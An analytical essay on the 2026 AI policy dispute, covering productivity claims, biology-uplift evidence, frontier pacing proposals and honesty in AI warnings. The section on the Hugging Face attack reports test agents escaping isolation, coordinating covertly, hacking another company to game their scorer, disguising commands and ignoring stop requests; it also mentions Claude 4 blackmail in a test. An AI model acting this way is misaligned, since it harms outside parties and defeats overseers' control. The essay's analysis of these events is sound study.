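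The effect of the 80% on productivity is less clear. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March, and their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high as well. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology and not "a great leap".

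Cautious optimists have sometimes underestimated AI progress rather than overestimated it. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025) introduces Clark as someone who has repeatedly done so. He expected AI to bring economic growth of 3–5% a year, well below the 10–20% that his co-founder Amodei has suggested. Their disagreement is also still unresolved.

The figures on code also bear on Sacks's second claim. He was arguing against the story that one model would start to improve itself, accelerate and leave every competitor behind. He pointed out that the top models were close together and kept overtaking one another. He was right about that, as no developer has pulled far ahead since then, and Anthropic itself writes of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

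He was less right to treat the whole idea as hype. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

The company also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability they could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. This is far from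 a runaway process, but it is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of models that need a person to prompt and check them at every step.

### Two warnings about misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, found no strong evidence of misuse, and released the full version that November. Amodei, who helped develop GPT-2, has since said that the models of 2019 were "barely able to give a coherent sentence or a coherent paragraph".

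OpenAI's warning did not come true for GPT-2. The mistake did little harm, since outsiders lost only nine months' use of a weak model, and OpenAI had partly meant the delay as an experiment in how to publish such work. Accelerationists can still fairly cite it, because when a company raises the alarm too early, its later warnings are easier to ignore.

Amodei's warning about biology is harder to judge. He told the Senate that existing models could fill in some of the steps that are difficult to learn from textbooks, "but incompletely and unreliably". On a straightforward extrapolation, he said, models two or three years later might fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Developers did put some in place, so the lack of an attack doesn't refute him. A better test would measure what people can do with the models when the guardrails are removed.

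*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks between June and August 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

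AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so AI looks like it helped modestly. Both groups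 named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

So in mid-2025 the models had not filled in all the missing pieces for beginners. On one of the harder tasks they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues think beginners may know too little to spot the mistakes. The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

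The trial ended about a month after the early end of Amodei's window. By the late end, July 2026, developers had released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Amodei also spoke of a "substantial risk", which a single negative result can't refute. This one does make the risk look smaller than it did in 2023, at least for people with no training.

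### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and ran them as agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of these agents found an unapproved way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and started working together. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

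According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, but the company did not connect its agents with the attack until the next day.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out more about the program that scored their test so that they could fool it, according to Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). They already had a way to get the answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer OpenAI was using made no such check, so they gained nothing. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for the answers, and Cotra wrote that she had been very wrong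 about their aims. She was one of three people whom OpenAI let study the agents' records on its premises for six days, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their visit.

Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier methods.

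OpenAI's account includes a picture of the boat-racing program that Clark and Amodei wrote about in 2016. The comparison is fair because in both cases people rewarded a system for a score and it pursued the score in a way they hadn't intended. Unlike the boat, which could only drive in circles, these agents could break into another company.

This is the main evidence against Andreessen's claim about goals. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which weakens the possible reply that they were only doing the task people had set them. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but with few exceptions they took part anyway, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that one agent handed out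 hundreds of assignments to others. Andreessen may still be right that AI doesn't want anything in the way an animal does, but it could still be dangerous if it can plan and persist as though it did.

The attack counts against Sacks's "zero" for the same reason. It supports the cautious optimists' argument that developers can't reliably predict what training produces, and their worry that people may not be able to trust what they observe. Cotra reports that in about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent had disguised a command it ran. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but a person reading the transcripts could have been misled too.

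The attack doesn't show that the agents wished anyone harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, given them tasks that may have been impossible, and removed some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. The attack has no bearing on the forecasts about jobs or biology.

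Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though nobody has a way to measure that distance. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test would still need much greater abilities, and probably much more lasting aims, to take power from people. But Cotra had studied the records closely and had expected something milder, so her surprise is stronger evidence than most people's.

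Huang's view that safety is an engineering problem also gets some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. One of its teams had seen some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how much those signs mattered. Better monitoring might well have prevented the attack. But OpenAI is one of the most capable developers in the world, and it still failed to recognize the problem in about six weeks.

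Newsbeast mentions similar incidents with models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents had also cheated in tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies how AI agents behave, thinks this means the problem may have a more fundamental cause than one badly designed test. The main dispute of the autumn became what developers and governments should do about it.

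### What quiet years can show

Accelerationists can fairly say that none of these events was a catastrophe. More than three years after the warnings of 2023, AI has not killed large numbers of people. Sacks took the absence of disaster as a sign that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and it does support his view, though only slightly.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year or 5% a year. Three years without a catastrophe have a probability of 99.7% on the first view and 85.7% on the second, so this person should lower the probability they give the second view from 50% to about 46%. It would take 44 such years in total to bring it below 10%. At the usual 95% confidence level, three years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 63%, which hardly anyone has claimed.

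Even this overstates how much evidence the quiet years provide, because it treats the risk as constant. If the danger comes from systems more capable than any that exist, the years before someone builds them do not test whether it is real.

Smaller events can be much more informative, provided the two views disagree about how likely they are. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance to the view that capable agents will often escape their developers' control. They also thought something like the Hugging Face attack had a 50% chance of happening by now if that view was right, and a 5% chance if it was wrong. After the attack, they should give the view about a 71% chance. These numbers are invented. Hardly anyone wrote down their own beforehand, so both sides can easily say the attack was what they expected.

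The same arithmetic also creates a problem for cautious optimists. If years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against a small probability of one, someone could warn of it for decades without ever having to admit a mistake. Amodei's dated forecasts, including the ones he got wrong, are useful because they can be checked.

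## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier development

In September 2026 Amodei made another forecast with a specific date, and this time he asked the whole industry to slow down because of it. Until that summer the two camps had argued mostly about how dangerous AI is and which safeguards it needs, while Anthropic and its rivals kept training stronger models. Once some developers proposed limits on how fast AI is developed, accelerationists had a specific policy to oppose.

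### From the open letter to the September essay

In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, Scientific American reported. It gave few details beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. By August, more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier AI company had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter called on the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

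Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow it down is a good way to deal with those risks. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on the blog thezvi, as saying that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". They want to limit a surge that hasn't happened yet, so an accelerationist who thinks it will never happen would lose little by agreeing.

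In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) goes further and asks companies to slow down from their present pace. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to solve alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Bostrom's model supports this argument, since it also makes waiting most valuable once there is a capable system to study. But the argument only covers alignment research. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to set up testing agencies and write the laws that Amodei now wants passed quickly.

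Two developments changed his mind. One is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to its growing ability to help build the next generation. The public evidence of a speed-up is mixed. Fist and Khan point out that Anthropic's own report on its Mythos 5 model suggests a steeper trend, whereas an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August, though one that began in the summer might not have shown up by then. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own claims.

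The other development was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could exist in 6–12 months, between March and September 2027, and seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He is forecasting what a swarm could do, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if no such attack happened in 2027. To test his forecast, researchers would have to see whether agents can seize large numbers of machines on a closed network.

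He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so he wants governments to grant limited exemptions for work on safety.
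3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and deal with the risk that a country secretly breaks its promise.

He thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time well. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he wants them to spend it on better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI missed its own warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and fixing that operational failure doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

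### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. He considers voluntary promises insufficient because a single company that breaks one can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The table lists each principle alongside what Anthropic already does, drawing mainly on InfoCom and UA.News.

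| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release, and public reports of serious incidents | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a dangerous model | Tests its models before release |
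| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts with employee-like access | Has begun to work with some |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

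For the last principle, Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable, but he prefers capability thresholds set by a regulator. Thresholds suit the purpose better because a company that improved its safeguards could continue, whereas a cap would hold back careful and careless companies alike. Thresholds require measuring both capabilities and safeguards, however, and a model that recognises that it is being tested could distort both measurements.

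Anthropic moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said no security incident prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, but Amodei has promised a longer delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

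Lotz reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay is a real commercial sacrifice, but it is still very short compared with the year or two that Amodei himself thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. A new model can help build its successor by writing code, running experiments and suggesting training methods. If the successor is better at this work, the model after that arrives sooner. Amodei's rule would require a wait just after training, so people could study the new model before it helped build the next one. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

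Suppose that today's best model can help people build the next one in 180 days, and that each new model halves the time. Six generations would then take about 354 days, with the last taking about six. A 90-day halt to all capabilities research after each model would lengthen the first step from 180 to 270 days and the last from about six to 96. A fixed halt therefore has the greatest proportional effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when people would most need time to think.

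However, the rule Anthropic has adopted stops only the *new* model from doing capabilities research, so its predecessors can keep working. The table shows how long the six generations would take in this invented example, starting just after today's best model has finished training.

| Wait after each model | Older models continue the research | All capabilities research stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354 days | 354 days |
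| 14 days | 395 days | 438 days |
| 60 days | 503 days | 714 days |
| 90 days | 563 days | 894 days |

If older models keep working during each 90-day wait, the rule adds about 210 days instead of 540. Evaluators could also fall behind, because on day 563 the three newest models would all be in their waiting periods and would have to be studied at once. Even so, people would have 90 days to examine each model before it helped build another, however much time the rule adds overall.

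A company could get around it in other ways. Anthropic's rule applies to models that advance the frontier, and the proposed law to significantly more powerful models, so a company might make many small improvements that each fall below the threshold. It could also use a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended. The exemption for safety work is hard to police because some research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, Claude agents have worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This is safety research, but a method that gets more out of a strong model also makes it more useful. A regulator could close some of these gaps if it had the power to block any model above a threshold, whether people or AI had built it.

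Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. Now he thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes that Claude would take six more generations to reach the dangerous level, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks, or about six if older models carry on as in the example. That would slow a runaway process very little. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he may lengthen it. The wait can at least show whether a company can keep such a rule in daily work before Congress imposes a longer one on everybody.

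### Support with conditions

Altman agreed within hours of the September essay and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, also supported the idea. Fist and Khan list Demis Hassabis, whom they describe as Google DeepMind's former chief executive, among the leaders who have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development.

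Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", according to The Indian Express. His condition was that a handful of companies must not end up controlling the oversight. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was more hesitant about imposing measures on other companies. He preferred enforceable standards, containment and independent evaluation, a position close to much of Amodei's plan apart from the speed limit.

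Altman and Brockman published their proposal to limit superintelligence on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The cap would rise in stages, and a company would have to show that it can handle the risks of one stage before moving to the next. It would first have to show that people can see and understand what the model is doing. Like Amodei's thresholds, the proposal ties progress in capabilities to progress in safety.

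They propose to measure a model's intelligence by its *perplexity*, which is lower the better the model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. A more serious problem is that perplexity measures text prediction, which isn't the ability that caused the trouble in July. Training with rewards can make an agent more persistent or better at hacking without improving its predictions, so a model could become more dangerous while staying under the cap.

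OpenAI's statement also leaves out what the government should do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had separately called for mandatory national rules on independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, but those rules would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

### Against a common brake

Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He says Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and that it didn't demand that rivals do the same. The argument works well for faults that drive customers away, but less well for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked.

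Huang says America can lead and do it safely. He advises companies to pace themselves if they feel out of control, but this depends on them noticing that they are, and OpenAI took about six weeks to recognise the problem in its own agents. An outside evaluator might have noticed sooner, so even someone who rejects Amodei's other steps has a reason to accept the first.

President Trump rejects the premise. He telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a technology summit, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump said that robots would not take over, called the whole idea a "hoax", and later added that "whoever wins AI wins". If the danger is imaginary, any delay only helps China, so his conclusion follows from his premises. But "hoax" is hard to defend, because OpenAI itself reported the attack by its agents and Hugging Face confirmed it. Sacks objects mainly to Anthropic, which he accuses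 of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether a slower pace would make AI safer.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, objects to the reasoning behind AI safety, arguing that ideas from effective altruism let a hypothetical future catastrophe outweigh losses that people bear today. Bostrom's 2003 calculation shows that this can happen. But Amodei is mainly worried about damage in 2027, and people can take that seriously without counting those who might someday live in distant galaxies.

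Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, defends pacing from the accelerationist side. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a saying popular with soldiers that people who hurry make mistakes and finish later. Recent events give this some support, since OpenAI's carelessness slowed it down when it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after its security incidents. Fist and Khan describe a similar political danger. If AI frightens the public, they argue, politicians may pass something much cruder than pacing, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. They also argue that people and chips taken off automated AI research could help other industries use existing AI. An accelerationist who mainly wants cures and growth could accept that trade, unless they think only stronger models will deliver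 the cures.

### Too little, too late?

David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, wants "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". He told The Indian Express that what AI companies are doing "could kill us all" and that regulation isn't enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the second essay by promoting the bill he wrote with Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

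The disagreement between Krueger and Amodei is largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On thezvi, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If they are right, a 90-day wait is mostly useful as practice. If one or two years would be enough, a moratorium with no end date would delay AI's benefits much longer than safety requires.

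### China, cheating and the regulator

Opponents most often object that China will not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the worked example, a 90-day rule adds about seven months over six generations if older models keep working, and about 18 months if research stops. An American rule could therefore use up the entire lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on American progress. For example, they can benefit from it through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

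Amodei's main answer is to lengthen the American lead. In January he urged a ban on selling China chips and chip-making equipment. He also wants Congress to cut off remote access from China to data centres, and to act against distillation and the theft of model weights. A reader of Fist and Khan's article asked how they could recommend both pacing and a longer American lead, since extending the lead seems to mean racing ahead. Export controls largely avoid that contradiction because they slow China without requiring stronger American models, but they may also make China less willing to sign an agreement. Lifland thinks no realistic lead would be long enough. He favours an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still refused a deal, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The two governments have so far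 agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a joint limit on the pace of development.

Nobody can rely on a limit on AI development without a way to catch violations. Anthropic conceded in June that laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. A large training run is hard to hide from someone with access to the data centre, because it needs many chips running for weeks. The waiting period depends on knowing what a finished model is being used for, which is much harder to see. To find out, an evaluator would have to read internal logs and talk to staff.

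Embedded evaluators could verify compliance if companies let them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could satisfy a risk-assessment law with a report written only to comply. A US law with penalties would help with both problems, but it would not affect a laboratory in China. The difficulty of verification is therefore a much stronger objection to a treaty than to a domestic law. Fist and Khan want the government to invest in verification technology now, so that the option exists if it is needed.

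Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it. He also thinks that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. Jack Dorsey, the former chief executive of Twitter, supports independent evaluation but similarly argues that "protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal'".

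Amodei's plan limits the regulator's monopoly in some ways. Licensed outsiders could run tests, states could pass stricter laws, and companies would stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed every rule. These measures protect the public from a regulator that does too little, but they don't protect a company from one that abuses its power, for example by blocking a model because its developer has annoyed the White House. Some proposals before the Senate address such abuse better by having a court decide whether to block a model in the most serious cases.

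Congress could also limit officials' discretion by writing the thresholds into the law, while Amodei would let the agency set them. Fist and Khan think that specific thresholds could help the camps compromise, because someone who expects no surge in automated research could accept a limit that applies only during one. But fixed numbers go out of date quickly in this field, as the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 did.

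## Whether naming the downsides is more honest

Outsiders mostly have to take AI companies' word for how fast their systems are improving, so it matters whether the people who run those companies are honest. Cautious optimists tend to think they are more honest because they talk about harm as well as benefits. Accelerationists also think they are the more honest side. Andreessen's manifesto begins, "We are being lied to." Amodei has made the same accusation. On a podcast in July 2025, he angrily denied wanting to control the industry and called the claim an outrageous lie, according to Fortune (2025).

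People mean at least four things by "honest". *Sincerity* is saying what one believes. *Completeness* is including what the listener needs to know. *Calibration* is being as confident as the evidence warrants, and *consistency* is acting in line with what one says.

A person can be honest in one way but not in another, as when selling a house. If a seller means his praise of the kitchen but keeps quiet about a leaking roof, his account is sincere but incomplete. A seller who has never looked at the roof and swears that it's sound may also be sincere, but he is much more confident than he should be. A third seller warns buyers that the roof could leak, yet keeps his piano under it. He might be lying about the roof, or he might have nowhere else to put the piano.

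Only insincerity is lying in the usual sense of saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. In much of the quarrel over AI, people call each other liars when they have evidence, at most, that the other side has left something out or is overconfident.

### The duty to warn

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei, talking about jobs, said that AI's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years and wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" it.

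He argues that the builders see what their systems can do before anyone else does, and that other people could prepare if they knew. If the builders keep quiet, those people will go on planning careers and passing laws based on false beliefs about AI. A drug company that learns of a side effect in its trials has a duty to tell patients for the same reasons.

The duty is stronger when no law requires disclosure. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, published with a television interview with Amodei in November 2025, pointed out that Congress had not required commercial developers to test their models for safety. The public therefore learned mostly what companies chose to publish. Clark is trying to change that by asking the public to "force us" to share data, a requirement that would bind even companies whose leaders feel no such duty.

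Clark also wants people in AI to be "more honest about our feelings". He said that everyone at the conference felt anxious, excited and worried, but had hardly mentioned it all weekend. The public can learn something from insiders' anxiety about how the work looks from inside, though it is a poor measure of the danger. Clark seems to value this honesty partly because it might make insiders better listeners. He described a relative, a schoolteacher, who had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and screaming at it in vain. He suspects that many people have such dreams. He wants AI developers to spend less time persuading the public of their own fears and more time asking other people about theirs.

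The Axios article reports that Amodei stated publicly a fear about jobs that other leading AI executives had shared with its reporters privately. If so, those executives withheld a concern that the public would want to know about, and any of them who also reassured the public about jobs was insincere. But Axios doesn't name them, so readers can't compare their private remarks with their public ones.

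Naming the risks doesn't require pessimism. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, calls himself a techno-optimist too. He argues that an optimist should recognise the risks and work on them, so that the promised benefits arrive. He lists what the manifesto leaves out, including Chernobyl, the threat of nuclear war and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. His best example of how worrying about a technology can help people get more out of it is airworthiness regulation, which he credits with making flying extremely safe.

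A manifesto can't mention everything, but a reader deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know how earlier technologies went wrong and what people did about it. Marcus is less fair when he says the manifesto cites no empirical study, since Andreessen relies on Nordhaus's estimate of how little innovators keep of the value they create.

A polite tone can also be mistaken for candour. The Fortune journalist Rachyl Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, compared Andreessen's manifesto with remarks that Altman made at a conference the next day. Both men doubted that a universal basic income would be enough, and both thought safety shouldn't stand in the way of releasing new technology. Altman caused far less outcry because he spoke more politely, though he gave no fuller an account of those points than Andreessen did.

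### When a warning claims too much

The duty to disclose is easiest to defend for facts that only the company has. Anthropic, for example, published its finding that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, which outsiders would have struggled to discover before the release. A forecast about jobs depends only partly on such facts. Amodei probably knows better than almost anyone what Claude will be able to do next year, but employers' staffing decisions also depend on prices, customers, laws and habit, and he has no inside knowledge of those.

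LeCun makes this objection more rudely. In April 2026 he said that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, according to Business Today's *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'* (2026). He added that AI leaders in general aren't qualified to predict employment. LeCun is an AI leader himself, so by that standard he can say that Amodei doesn't know, but he can't be sure that Amodei is wrong. He separately criticises the effect of such warnings on people in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026), and that criticism could be true even if the forecast were accurate.

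Amodei could meet the objection by separating what he knows from what he is guessing. Anthropic's Economic Index, a collection of data on how people in different occupations use Claude, comes closer to what the duty requires than his unemployment figure does. In May, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was "changing the narrative" about white-collar jobs. Revising a forecast isn't dishonest, and the employment figures gave him a reason to do it. Still, people who had taken the 2025 version for inside knowledge could fairly feel that he had oversold it.

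*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a think-tank paper hostile to AI alarm, has a useful term, *threat inflation*, for rhetoric that exaggerates a danger to frighten people into extreme measures. It also grants that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics have discussed those threats calmly. So even committed opponents of AI panic can accept that people should name the risks, while objecting to how confidently some people do it.

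Andreessen is right that a warning can also be incomplete. Someone who describes an engineered pandemic but never mentions the patients who would die waiting for an AI-designed drug leaves out much of what a listener needs to judge a delay in AI development. Amodei included both benefits and harms when he told Axios about a future in which "cancer is cured", the economy grows at 10% a year and 20% of people have no job.

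Some people sincerely think the risk is negligible, and they aren't lying or withholding anything they believe when they say so. If Huang believes there is a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030, critics can dispute his calibration but not his sincerity. Taken literally, though, zero is a peculiar estimate, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by some factor, so no evidence could ever raise it above zero.

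Huang was presumably speaking loosely, as people normally do, and meant a chance too small to worry about. For most dangers, the difference between that and zero is harmless. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive means eight million expected deaths. Someone who believes the chance is one in a thousand but tells the public it is zero is therefore leaving out a very large expected harm, even if their advice to carry on would be the same.

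Andreessen's opening line has a similar problem. According to 404 Media, the supposed lies include claims that technology threatens health and ruins the environment, as well as the claims about jobs and wages. For these to be lies, the people making them would have to disbelieve them, and Andreessen's arguments about growth don't show that. Some of the claims are plainly true of particular technologies, such as leaded petrol, which did threaten health. At best, his arguments show that the claims are one-sided or mistaken about technology as a whole. "We are being told a one-sided story" would have been easier to defend.

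### Warning about AI while building it

Amodei gave Axios his warning about unemployment after a day onstage showing off how well his company's models write code. He acknowledged the contradiction but said workers were "already a little bit better off" if he managed to warn them.

When LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that Amodei "is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'". The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports his two explanations for this. Either Amodei is "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he has a "huge superiority complex" and thinks only he is enlightened enough to have AI. LeCun also called him "deluded" about the dangers and power of current systems.

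"Dishonest" and "deluded" are competing explanations, because a deluded person believes what he says. LeCun also misses Anthropic's own explanation, that others will build the technology anyway and a careful company at the frontier can make them safer. This may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for Anthropic, but someone who believes it can warn about AI and build it without contradicting himself.

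Building AI is therefore weak evidence that Amodei doesn't mean his warnings. A better test is whether he makes sacrifices that only make sense if he does. In the Axios interview, he suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models and redistribute it, and said this wasn't in his economic interest. But the tax costs him nothing unless it is enacted. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is better evidence that he means them, because the company gives up time in a close race.

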